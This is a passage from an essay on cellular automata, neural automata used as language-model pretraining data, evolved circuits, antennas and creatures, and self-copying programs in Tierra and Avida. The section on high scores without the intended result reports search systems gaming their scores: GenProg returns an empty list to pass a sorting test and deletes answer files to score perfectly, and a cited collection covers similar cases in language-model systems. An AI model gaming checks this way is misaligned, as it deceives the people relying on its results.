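In 1978 Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin published a rule that works in much the same way, although they designed it to study reliable computation. A white cell takes the majority colour of itself and the first and third cells to its left. A black cell does the same with the cells to its right. In the 1993 experiments by Mitchell and colleagues, this rule correctly classified about 98% of test rows whose share of black cells was spread evenly from none to all. The best evolved rule reached 95% but did much worse on longer rows, while the hand-designed rule stayed about as accurate.

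Later searches did better. David Andre and colleagues used genetic programming, which evolves programs instead of fixed-length strings, and about 2,500 times as much computation as the original runs. Hugues Juillé and Jordan Pollack adjusted the starting rows during the search so that they continued to separate good rules from better ones. Their rule beats the hand-designed one on 149 cells, but Crutchfield and colleagues note that its score falls faster as the row gets longer.

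No search will find a perfect rule, because Mark Land and Richard Belew proved in 1995 that no two-colour rule with a fixed neighbourhood can solve the task for rows of every length. A short argument shows why. A perfect rule can never turn a white majority into a black one, because from then on it would have to finish in black. It must also leave an all-white or all-black row unchanged. Suppose such a rule increases the number of black cells on some ring. We can join many copies of this pattern end to end and add a solid block of one colour, just long enough that white cells outnumber black by exactly one. In the next step, every copy gains at least one black cell. Only a few cells near the ends of the solid block can behave differently, and their number does not depend on how many copies there are. With enough copies, black therefore becomes the majority, which a perfect rule cannot allow.

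The same argument with the colours swapped rules out any decrease. So a perfect rule could never change the number of black cells, which means it could never turn a mixed row into a single colour.

No single rule can always identify the majority colour, but Henryk Fukś showed that two rules in succession can. Rule 184 runs first, for half as many steps as there are cells. It moves black cells about without changing their number, until only cells of the majority colour have neighbours of their own colour. Rule 232 then spreads that colour by giving each cell the majority colour of its three-cell neighbourhood. But something outside the automaton has to count the steps and switch the rules.

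### The edge of chaos

The majority experiments began as a check on an earlier result. Christopher Langton had looked for a number that would predict how a rule behaves. His λ (lambda) is the share of entries in the rule table that give any state other than a chosen "quiescent" one. If white is the quiescent state, Rule 30 has a λ of 0.5 because four of its eight entries give black, and Rule 110 has a λ of 0.625 because five do.

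Langton sampled rules at random and found that typical behaviour changes as λ rises from zero. At first most rules produce patterns that settle down, then patterns that repeat, then long-lived complicated patterns, and finally patterns that look random. These are Wolfram's classes 1, 2, 4 and 3, in that order. Computing requires storing information and sending it over long distances, so Langton suggested that rules capable of complex computation are most likely to lie near the transition between order and randomness, the "edge of chaos". With two colours the sequence reverses as λ rises from 0.5 to 1, so there are two transitions.

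λ describes the average rule, and individual rules can be very different. Rule 204, which leaves every cell as it is, has the same λ as Rule 30. Langton claimed only that λ predicts behaviour well when the set of possible rules is large.

In 1988 Norman Packard tested whether evolution favours the edge of chaos. He used a genetic algorithm to evolve seven-cell rules for the majority task, starting from a population with λ spread evenly from 0 to 1. After 100 generations, the rules clustered around 0.24 and 0.83, close to where he had placed the two transitions between order and chaos, at about 0.25 and 0.80. He took this as evidence that evolution does favour the edge of chaos.

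Mitchell and colleagues could not reproduce the result. In 30 runs of a similar experiment, the λ values of their rules clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, with none near the two transitions. They also argued that values near 0.5 should be expected because the task treats the two colours alike. A rule with many more white outputs than black will reduce the number of black cells in some rows where black has a narrow majority, and may get them wrong. The hand-designed rule has a λ of exactly 0.5. The small gap between the two clusters came from the block-expanding rules. A rule that expands black blocks works better if it turns most other cells white, which lowers λ, and the reverse holds for a rule that expands white blocks.

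The group never found out why Packard's results were different. He had penalised new rules that were too similar to existing ones, but adding a similar mechanism to their own experiment changed little. They showed that the majority task cannot provide evidence that the edge of chaos matters for computation, because good rules for this task need a λ near 0.5 wherever the transitions lie. They did not rule out that it matters for computation in general.

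### Training the rule by gradient descent

A rule table is awkward to improve gradually. Each entry is either 0 or 1, and changing one of them can alter the whole pattern. A neural cellular automaton replaces the table with a small neural network, a formula that contains many adjustable numbers called weights. Each cell usually holds several numbers instead of a single colour. At every step, the same network takes the numbers in a cell's neighbourhood and calculates a change:

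new state = old state + f(states in the neighbourhood)

Here f is the network. Because its weights can change by tiny amounts, a computer can work back through all the steps to calculate how each weight affected the final error, then adjust all the weights at once. This method, gradient descent, gives the direction in which to change every weight, while a genetic algorithm only shows which rules scored higher.

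Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues made the method widely known with *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020). Each cell held 16 numbers, four of which gave its colour and opacity. Each round of training started with one live cell on an empty grid, ran the automaton for 64 to 96 steps, and adjusted the weights to bring the result closer to a target picture, such as a lizard. After many rounds, the single cell grew into the picture. At first the pictures often decayed or grew out of shape if the automaton ran for longer. The researchers made the shape stable by training further from finished pictures. When they also erased parts of these pictures, the automaton learned to grow the missing parts back.

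The automaton contributes something here, because the picture forms and repairs itself although no cell has access to the whole. But the researchers supplied the picture, and training stored it in the weights. Others have trained automata without a target picture. *Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which several networks compete for space on one grid.

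Some researchers have tried neural automata on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of reasoning puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how the first grid of each pair turns into the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. In *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI*, Xu and Miikkulainen (2025) used the first grid of each pair as the starting configuration, trained an automaton by gradient descent to produce the second, and then ran it on the new grid. They call the approach promising and efficient for a range of puzzles. *ARC-NCA* (2025) also applied neural automata to ARC, and *CAX* (2024) applied them to a version in which each grid is a single row. The single-row puzzles include moving a block by three cells, filling a space and recolouring blocks according to their size.

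Puzzles like these suit an automaton because the answer is a changed grid, which small repeated changes can often produce. However, Xu and Miikkulainen's automata learn their update rules from a puzzle's own examples, so learning to fill spaces doesn't teach an automaton to recolour blocks. The training method and the general form of the automaton carry over from one puzzle to the next, but the rule has to be learned again.

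In other work the automaton stays fixed and a separate system learns to control it. Lenia is an automaton whose cells hold any value between 0 and 1. Each cell takes a weighted sum u of the values around it and calculates its growth as

2 exp(−(u − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1

This is 1 when u equals the preferred value μ and approaches −1 when u is far from it. σ sets the width of the favourable range. Each step adds one-tenth of the result to the cell's value, which is kept between 0 and 1. The best-known pattern, the orbium, glides across the grid for ever if nothing disturbs it.

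In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called CARL to add or remove activity in a few Lenia cells at a time. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to rewards. CARL learned to create moving patterns and steer them, and people could guide a pattern through a maze by giving CARL directions. Lenia's patterns hold together and move by themselves, but steering them depends on the trained agent's skill.

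### Automata as training data

An automaton can also generate training data for another system. A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next token, usually a word or part of a word. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) adapted the design of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict rows of cells instead. They selected some of the 256 simplest rules and trained a separate model on each, using sequences of 60 rows of 100 cells.

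They then froze the inner part of each model and trained only its input and output layers on three new tasks. In the first, squares on a grid changed colour in a fixed order, and the model had to predict the next grid. In the second, shapes changed colour, rotated and moved at the same time. The third was to predict the next move in chess games between strong players. Models first trained on rules from Wolfram's classes 3 and 4 generally learned the grid tasks faster than those first trained on classes 1 and 2, and class 4 gave the best results on chess.

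Predicting the next row requires only the current row and a table of eight entries, but the models trained on more complicated patterns also used earlier rows. Zhang and colleagues think this is what helped on the new tasks, and they conjecture that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity".

The experiments do not support such a broad claim. They mainly compare automata with one another, so they cannot show that automaton data is a good substitute for text or chess games. The models also needed training data from each new task. Some of the results are hard to reconcile with the explanation. Rules 105, 146 and 150 did poorly on the harder tasks, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their patterns are too random to learn from. But Rule 150 simply makes a cell black if an odd number of the three cells above it are black, and Rule 105 always gives the opposite colour.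 Shortcuts like the one for Rule 90 can predict both. The paper also cites Mitchell and colleagues' 1993 experiments as support for the edge of chaos, although those experiments found no evidence for it.

Automaton data may have a more practical use in preparing a model to learn from ordinary text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) includes cellular automata among several kinds of rule-generated data for this warm-up stage. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on neural automata with random, untrained weights. Each automaton ran on a 12 × 12 grid whose cells had ten possible states. The researchers cut each grid into 2 × 2 squares and treated each of the 10,000 possible squares as a token. They used a file-compression program to discard sequences that were too regular. Since every sequence came from a different automaton, a model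 could predict it well only by inferring the hidden rule from the earlier grids.

Lee and colleagues warmed up each model on 164 million of these tokens, then trained it on text, mathematics or computer code. They measured perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In models with 400 million to 3 billion weights, the warm-up typically lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%, and by 8.6% in the best case. It worked better than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Gains on reasoning tests varied. With 32 attempts per problem, the share of school mathematics problems solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. With four attempts per problem on a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

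Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, the parts of the model that use information from earlier tokens. When Lee and colleagues reset these layers after the warm-up, the model lost more of the gain than when they reset any other part.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found a smaller advantage in a broader comparison. They trained models with 3 billion weights on 21 billion tokens from each of four mixtures of text, code and mathematics. A warm-up on neural automata raised the average score on ten tests by 1.2 percentage points and helped with three of the four mixtures. Strings of matching brackets did about as well, with a gain of 1.3 points, while additional ordinary text gave a gain of 0.2. An exercise in removing repeated tokens lowered the score by 7.2 points.

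Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the useful exercises all require the model to find a particular earlier place in the sequence. A closing bracket has to match its opening bracket, and a cell's next state depends on the same part of the previous grid. If they are right, automata are one convenient source of such practice among several. Their largest experiments, with 7 billion weights or 100 billion tokens, used only brackets, so they do not show whether the benefit from automata lasts at that scale.

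Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, found a simpler explanation for at least part of the gain. They repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments with a model of 400 million weights, and the warm-up improved perplexity by 5.4%. Then they changed the size of the random starting numbers in the model's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. This improved the model without a warm-up by 9.0%, and the warm-up no longer made any difference. Lee and colleagues had not tried this change, though they had tested another way of choosing the starting weights and found that the warm-up still did better.

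Stern and colleagues also asked whether the computing time for a warm-up would be better used for training on text. In every comparison with equal computation, models trained only on ordinary text predicted new text at least as well as models warmed up on automaton data, even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and had to be repeated. When the warm-up was added on top of the text training, it helped with 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but with the better starting weights the advantage had disappeared by one billion tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured test scores instead of text prediction and did not vary the starting weights, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. However, overall test scores also mostly failed to improve in Stern and colleagues' experiments.

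One reason may be forgetting, since the models got worse at predicting automata as soon as training on text began. Stern and colleagues prevented this by making automaton data 5% of every batch throughout training. The models then kept improving at predicting automata but did not become significantly better at predicting text.

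## What has evolutionary search designed, and why do the designs surprise people?

The best majority rule that Mitchell's group evolved was a table of only 128 bits, yet the group needed a model of moving particles to explain how it worked. Other researchers have used the same kind of search to design electronic circuits, antennas and simulated animals. These candidates are more complicated, and their scores depend on real or simulated physics. Some of the resulting designs work well in ways that no engineer would have chosen, while others earned high scores without doing the intended job.

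### A circuit that tells two tones apart

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic units whose functions and connections the user sets by loading a string of bits. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996), the circuit had to tell apart two tones, one that switches on and off 1,000 times a second and one that does so 10,000 times a second. Its output should stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other.

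A clock to time the signals would have made this easy, but Thompson did not provide one. A logic unit reacts within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while one cycle lasts 100,000 nanoseconds for the faster tone and a million for the slower one. Many people told Thompson that no arrangement of such fast parts could measure such long times.

The circuit had to fit into a corner of 10 × 10 units on a chip of 64 × 64, so it could use 100 units out of 4,096. Each unit took 18 bits to set, which made a string of 1,800 bits. The population was 50 strings. Each generation kept the best string unchanged and made the other 49 by crossover and mutation, with an average of 2.7 flipped bits per string. To score a string, a computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in random order. Apart from some scaling, the fitness function was

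fitness = | average output for the slow tone − average output for the fast tone |

Thompson's earlier score, which checked only whether the output counted as a digital 0 or 1, failed because it did not reward small improvements. The scaling was also necessary because, without it, circuits that passed the input straight to the output received a little fitness by accident, and the search never improved on them.

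The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on the screen, though the last stray spikes didn't disappear until around generation 4,100. Thompson continued the search and analysed the best circuit of generation 5,000. The experiment took two to three weeks, almost all of it spent testing circuits for five seconds each.

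To see which parts of the circuit mattered, Thompson first traced every path by which a signal could reach the output, and found that about half of the circuit had no such path. He then wrote a program to test the units themselves:

1. Pick a unit at random and clamp it, which means fixing its output at a constant 0 or 1.
2. Measure the circuit's fitness again, with longer tests than during evolution.
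3. If the fitness has dropped, release the unit. Otherwise leave it clamped.
4. Repeat until no more units can stay clamped.

At the end, 32 units were still free. Several had no connected path to the output, so they should not have been able to affect it. Clamping most of these caused small faults, such as stray pulses, but clamping one badly damaged the circuit, even though no other unit used its result. Thompson suggested that these units influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

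Later tests explained part of this. The unconnected units lie next to wires whose exact delays are critical, and changing those delays in a simulation had a similar effect to clamping the units. But Thompson still could not explain how the circuit measures time. While the input is high, every part of the circuit that he could observe is inactive. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output is correct for a pulse of that length. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips behaved this way. One guess is that electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip during the pulse.

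A circuit that depends on such effects also depends on its surroundings. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly across the roughly 10°C range the chip had experienced during evolution. When he warmed the chip beyond that range with a light bulb, or cooled it below by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. He also loaded the circuit into a different part of the same chip, where its fitness fell by about 7%. After 100 more generations there, the population again included a perfect circuit. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well.

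Soon afterwards the manufacturer discontinued the chip. Later chips had secret formats for their bit strings, which stopped this kind of work until outsiders decoded one format in 2015, according to *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021). Whitley and colleagues loaded the same simple oscillator onto four supposedly identical modern chips and measured frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 million cycles per second. Differences that large would be enough to upset a circuit that relies on exact delays. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated Thompson's experiment on a modern chip and again produced a circuit that tells the tones apart.

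### An antenna that flew in space

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission used three satellites, each about half a metre across, to measure the effects of solar activity on the Earth's magnetic field. Each satellite needed small antennas that would work over a wide range of directions. The mission's managers hired a contractor to design an antenna by conventional methods, while a group at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved another.

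Linden, Hornby and colleagues encoded an antenna as a list of building commands. The forward command adds a piece of wire of a given length, and three rotate commands turn the direction of building, each about a different axis. The sequence forward, rotate, forward produces a wire with one bend. Changing the angle of an early turn rotates everything built after it, so a small mutation can have a large effect on the shape. In the first version, the program evolved a single arm, which could branch, and copied it three times to complete the antenna.

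A simulator calculated how each antenna would perform, and the search tried to make this score as small as possible:

F = reflection × gain error × number of weak directions

Reflection depends on how much power bounces back from the antenna instead of going out. Gain is the signal's strength in a particular direction, in decibels relative to an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The last factor was a scaled count of the directions in which the gain fell below the minimum.

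While the first evolved antenna was going through its flight tests, the mission moved to a much lower orbit, and the antenna now also had to work for directions close to straight up. A symmetrical antenna with four arms sends no signal straight up, so the engineers changed the encoding to a single arm. They also ruled out branches, which had been hard to manufacture precisely. Since the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, they replaced the third factor with a measure of how evenly the signal spread around the antenna. For most directions, the new penalty for gain was:

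| Gain in that direction | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0 |
| Between 0 and 2 | 2 − gain |
| Below 0 | 2 + 3 × (shortfall below 0) |

A gain of 1 received a penalty of 1 point, while a gain of −1 received a penalty of 5. The program weighted each penalty by the importance of its direction and added them up. Modifying the software and evolving the new antenna took less than a month.

The result is a short wire with several odd bends, like a damaged paper clip. Linden and colleagues thought an expert would be unlikely to come up with it. On March 22, 2006, it became the first evolved hardware to go into space. Each satellite had two antennas. In tests on a model of the satellite, a pair of the contractor's antennas had an efficiency of 38%, one of each type 80%, and a pair of evolved antennas 93%. The evolved antenna took about three months of work, compared with five for the contractor's,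 and needed fewer parts. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008), in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, more cautiously called the performance of the two designs comparable.

### Bodies and brains that evolve together

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of rectangular blocks. Earlier projects had evolved controllers for bodies that a person had designed. Sims evolved the body and the controller together, so a change in either could make a different version of the other useful. For example, a change in the body could make a new way of moving possible.

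The encoding was a network of instructions for growing a creature. Each instruction described a block, its joint and the places where further blocks attached. An instruction could refer to itself, so one description of a segment could produce a whole tail, and one of a leg could produce several legs. Each instruction also contained a small control circuit, which the program copied along with the block. The circuit received signals from sensors for joint angles, touch and light, combined them using functions such as sums, memories and oscillators, and applied forces to the joints.

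Populations usually had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived each generation. Of the offspring, 40% came from one parent by mutation, 30% from crossover and 30% from grafting part of one parent's network onto another's. Different runs used different fitness functions, such as swimming speed, speed on land or jump height. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a computer with 32 processors.

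Some swimmers paddled with flippers or wagged a tail, and others wound through the water like snakes. On land, some creatures crawled like inchworms, some hopped, and some rocked themselves forward by waving a limb in the air. Sims also put one of the snake-like swimmers on land and evolved it further until it crawled. He remarked that it can be hard to tell how a creature's evolved controller works, and that one advantage of evolution is that people don't need to understand the controller to produce it. He hoped that similar methods might one day produce intelligent behaviour, even if the controller was too complicated for anyone to understand.

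### High scores without the intended result

Sims's first attempts to evolve walking creatures went wrong. He scored creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and the highest scorers were tall, stiff towers that fell over. He fixed the problem by letting each creature collapse before the scoring began. The simulator also calculated fast movements inaccurately, which let some swimmers gain energy from nowhere by twitching small body parts very quickly. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) tells the story of the falling towers along with 31 others from researchers in the field.

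Changing the score does not always help. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that could jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored creatures by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. The search produced a long pole with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air. It scored nearly ten times as high as earlier creatures, and Krcah discovered why only when he watched it move.

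Software tests have the same weakness. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, and its fitness function counts how many tests a program passes. In one trial, the tests for a sorting program checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score compared each program's output with the correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and from then on every candidate got a perfect score.

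Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that slows aircraft to a stop when they land on a ship. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. Some controllers applied so much force that its value was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then reported no strain on the aircraft or the pilot, although that force would have destroyed both in a real landing.

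We can't tell from these stories how often such things happen, because Lehman and colleagues picked the best from 90 submissions. They believe the most common kind of surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers wanted and what they rewarded. This also happens outside evolutionary search. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases, mostly from other kinds of machine learning, including systems built on language models. In many of them, the system exploits a badly chosen score.

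### Why the designs are hard to foresee and to understand

An engineer usually starts from designs that are known to work. Random variation tends to produce whatever is common among the possible candidates, which may be quite different. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved robots with two wheels and two light sensors to see whether they would steer towards a lamp in the textbook way, with each sensor driving the opposite wheel. Many of the robots instead approached the lamp in spinning loops. Watson and Ficici worked out that a huge range of settings produces spinning, while the textbook method needs a delicate balance. Spinning was also more reliable at high speeds and less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

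A design also depends on accidents in its history. Selection can only work on the candidates that exist, and later changes build on earlier ones. Within one of Sims's runs the creatures tended to become alike, but separate runs with the same fitness function produced completely different ways of moving. A design can also contain parts that do nothing, or parts that had no use when they first appeared but became useful later, like the checkerboard in the evolved majority rule. Someone who studies only the finished design cannot tell which parts are which.

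Selection also depends only on results, so any physical effect that raises the score can become part of the design. The makers of Thompson's chip intended its units to switch cleanly between 0 and 1, but the fitness function did not require this. During evolution, the output voltages of many circuits varied between the two levels in ways that Thompson thought a digital designer would find absurd.

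Finally, a typical fitness function doesn't reward designs that people can understand. Thompson explains that people can understand human designs because of how engineers work. Nobody can calculate how every piece of metal and silicon in a circuit affects every other, so engineers divide the circuit into parts, limit how the parts affect one another, and think about one part at a time. Evolutionary search only measures how well the whole circuit works, so it doesn't need separate parts with separate jobs. Bird and Layzell, who evolved oscillators (circuits that generate a regular signal), also found it difficult to work out how their circuits functioned, according to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004).

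People can reduce the problem by changing the encoding or the fitness function. The NASA engineers removed branches from their encoding and got an antenna that was easier to build. Sims's creatures have repeated limbs because his encoding made repetition easy. A fitness function can also penalize size or the number of connections, but a small design can still be hard to understand, as Thompson's 32 units show.

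### How this differs from an unpredictable automaton

Most of the surprises that Lehman and colleagues describe arose because it is hard to think of every way to earn a high score. They attribute the surprises partly to the fact that many programs have outcomes nobody can know without running them, but few of their examples depend on this. For example, someone who thought carefully about the score could have predicted the tall creature that falls over. Lehman and colleagues do warn that hindsight makes this look easier than it was.

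Thompson's circuit and Rule 30 are almost opposites. Rule 30 can be written on one line, but nobody knows how to find the colour of a distant cell without a long calculation. The circuit's output is easy to predict, because it is steady and correct for either tone, but nobody has fully explained how the circuit produces it. Better measurements might lead to an explanation of the circuit, but if Rule 30 is computationally irreducible, no further study of it will provide a short cut.

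The course of an evolutionary search can be hard to predict because it depends on thousands of random choices, but rough forecasts are often possible. Scores will probably rise for a while and then level off, and if there is an easy way to get a high score without doing the task, the search may well find it.

### What the successes have in common

The circuit, the antenna and the creatures all evolved to perform narrow tasks that a computer could score quickly. Thompson's search needed about 250,000 tests, which took about two weeks at five seconds each. If each test had taken a day, the search would have taken almost 700 years on a single chip. A run of Sims's program tested up to 30,000 creatures, each for about ten simulated seconds. AlphaEvolve, a recent system in which language models propose the changes, also needs automatic scoring.

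People also chose the encodings, and each encoding contained much knowledge about the problem. Sims gave his creatures joints, muscles and ready-made oscillators, which are very useful for rhythmic movement. Thompson chose the chip and the positions of the input and output. The NASA group knew from experience that a bent wire was a promising kind of antenna, and searched only among bent wires. When the satellites' orbit changed, the engineers realised that four arms would no longer be suitable, and they had to change the encoding and rewrite the fitness function before the search could start again.

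## What evolves when programs copy themselves?

In the searches described so far, a person wrote a fitness function, and the search program used it to decide which candidates to copy. In nature, organisms must reproduce by their own means, without such a score, and whatever leaves more copies becomes more common. Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, hardware or chemistry, have built computer worlds that work the same way, where programs have to copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Programs that copy themselves quickly and reliably crowd out the rest, so nobody needs to score them.

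### Tierra

An early example is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. Ordinary machine code evolves poorly because almost any random change breaks the program. Ray therefore designed a language with only 32 instructions, none of which contains a number. Each jump instruction is followed by a short pattern of 0s and 1s instead of a numbered address, and the program continues from the nearest place with the opposite pattern. For example, a jump followed by 0001 leads to 1110.

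The programs share a memory of about 60,000 instructions, under these rules:

- A program can write only in its own block of memory and in one extra block, where it builds its offspring. It can read and run other programs' code.
- The programs take turns on the processor.
- When the memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts to delete programs. It mostly takes the oldest, but programs that make many errors go sooner.
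- One bit flips at random for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and a slower background process flips bits anywhere in the memory.

Ray protected the blocks because programs tended to destroy each other on contact in simulations based on Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another.

He wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It has 80 instructions and does nothing except copy itself. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, subtracts one position from the other to get its length, reserves a block of memory that size and copies itself there, one instruction at a time. The first copy takes 839 steps. After about 400,000 steps, roughly 375 copies fill the available memory and the reaper starts removing programs.

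Parasites usually appear within the first few million steps. The ancestor marks the start of its copying code with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110, so a single flipped bit can turn the first pattern into the second. A program with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that part. Its offspring has no copying code, but when it searches for the pattern 1100, it may find the pattern in a neighbour and run the neighbour's code. If the parasites become too common, most have no host within reach and die out, and the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, like those of predators and prey.

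Other strategies followed over about a billion steps:

| Length | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 79 | Resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | Lives as a parasite alongside the resistant programs |
| 80 | Takes over the processor time of any parasite that runs its code, and uses it to make copies of itself |
| 61 | Copies itself only when similar programs are next to it |
| 27 | Sits between these cooperating programs and captures the processor as it passes from one to the other |

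Ray programmed none of this. "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types," he told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine.

The programs also became more efficient. When the rules favoured small size, one run produced a program of 22 instructions that copied itself in 146 steps, almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Other runs got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions. In a longer run, a program evolved that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one, a technique human programmers also use and call unrolling the loop.

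### How Tierra stalled

Ray also ran Tierra with each program given processor time in proportion to its length, so that longer programs were at no disadvantage. Programs of 80 to 90 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within a million or two steps, and the typical size changed little after that.

In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2002), Standish checked whether the extra length was useful. In a run of six billion steps, program length rose from 80 to as much as 526 instructions. Standish counted the positions in each program where a mutation could change how the program interacted with others. The ancestor had 62 such positions, while a 397-instruction program that appeared after 3.3 billion steps had only 28, so most of its code made no difference to its behaviour. Complexity did not increase during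 the run by this measure or a more elaborate one, although Standish notes that a much longer run might have been different.

The physicist Christoph Adami thinks Tierra's world was too simple, because the programs had nothing to exploit except one another. Science and Culture, an outlet that argues for intelligent design, quoted this explanation in August 2026 and rejected it, pointing out that Ray later let programs move between computers on a network and that this did not help. Ray started that experiment with programs that had two types of "cell", parallel processes with different jobs. According to *Evolution of Complexity*, the experiment would succeed if a third type evolved. Standish reports that the programs kept their multiple cells despite mutations, but did not become more complex.

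### Avida and the hardest operation

In Avida, a system that Adami's group developed from the same idea, programs that copy themselves can also earn extra processor time by performing calculations. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how evolution can produce an ability that requires many parts to work together.

The programs received strings of 32 bits and could earn rewards for nine logic operations. A program had to get all 32 bits of the answer right, and there was no credit for coming close. Of the 26 instructions in the language, only one performs logic. This is nand, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Programs have to build everything else from it. The hardest operation, EQU, gives 1 wherever the two inputs are equal, and it takes at least five nands. Here is one way to do it, with four bits instead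 of 32:

```
A                   1100
B                   1010
C = A nand B        0111
D = A nand C        1011
E = B nand C        1101
F = D nand E        0110
EQU = F nand F      1001
```

The reward doubled with each additional nand that an operation needed:

| Nands needed | Operations | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT, NAND | 2 |
| 2 | AND, "A or not B" | 4 |
| 3 | OR, "A and not B" | 8 |
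| 4 | NOR, XOR | 16 |
| 5 | EQU | 32 |

Rewards for different operations multiply, so a program that performs all nine gets about 33.6 million times as much processor time as one of the same length that performs none. Repeating an operation brings no extra reward.

Each population started with 3,600 copies of a handwritten ancestor. It had 50 instructions, of which it used 15 to copy itself, while the other 35 did nothing. No single mutation could give it even the simplest operation. The populations then evolved for about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations, with these results:

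| Operations that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed to find EQU even though they tried an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million when all nine operations earned rewards. There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions, so blind search had almost no chance of success.

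Lenski and colleagues traced every ancestor of the winning program in one population. EQU first appeared at the 111th genetic change, in a program of 60 instructions. Removing any one of 35 instructions would have stopped the program from performing EQU, but 22 of them were also necessary for simpler operations. Selection had therefore preserved most of the parts for their role in simpler operations before the last mutation connected them.

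Some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful when they appeared. The mutation just before EQU destroyed the NAND operation and cut the program's rate of reproduction by more than half. Only two individuals had this damaged program, and one of their descendants acquired EQU in the next step. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a mutation that had been harmful one step earlier.

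### Do the rewards smuggle in the result?

Science and Culture argues that Avida works only because its designers lead evolution to the answer step by step. It cites Adami's account of his early experiments, in which programs rewarded for adding numbers learned to do so only after he also rewarded them for reading and writing numbers, and then for writing out a number they had just read. Lenski and colleagues expected a similar complaint about EQU, and they reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages and that their control experiment confirms the need for them.

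This is a good answer to the objection that the result was built in. The rewards specified which outputs earned processor time, but not what code would produce them, and the 23 populations found many different solutions. None of the eight simpler operations was a required step, since each was missing from at least one of the programs that gave rise to EQU. The process is still evolution even though useful abilities are rewarded, because a bacterium that can digest a new sugar also gets more energy.

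The complaint does point to a real limit, however. People chose nine related operations that programs could build from the same instruction, and made the rewards increase steeply with difficulty. The experiment shows that mutation and selection can progress through such a series of rewarded steps, but not how often one exists without someone designing it.

### Copiers that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida began with a program that could already copy itself. Other researchers have looked for self-copying programs that arise without a designed ancestor. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* notes that John Koza found some by randomly searching programs written in Lisp. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) traces the idea back to Nils Barricelli's "numerical organisms".

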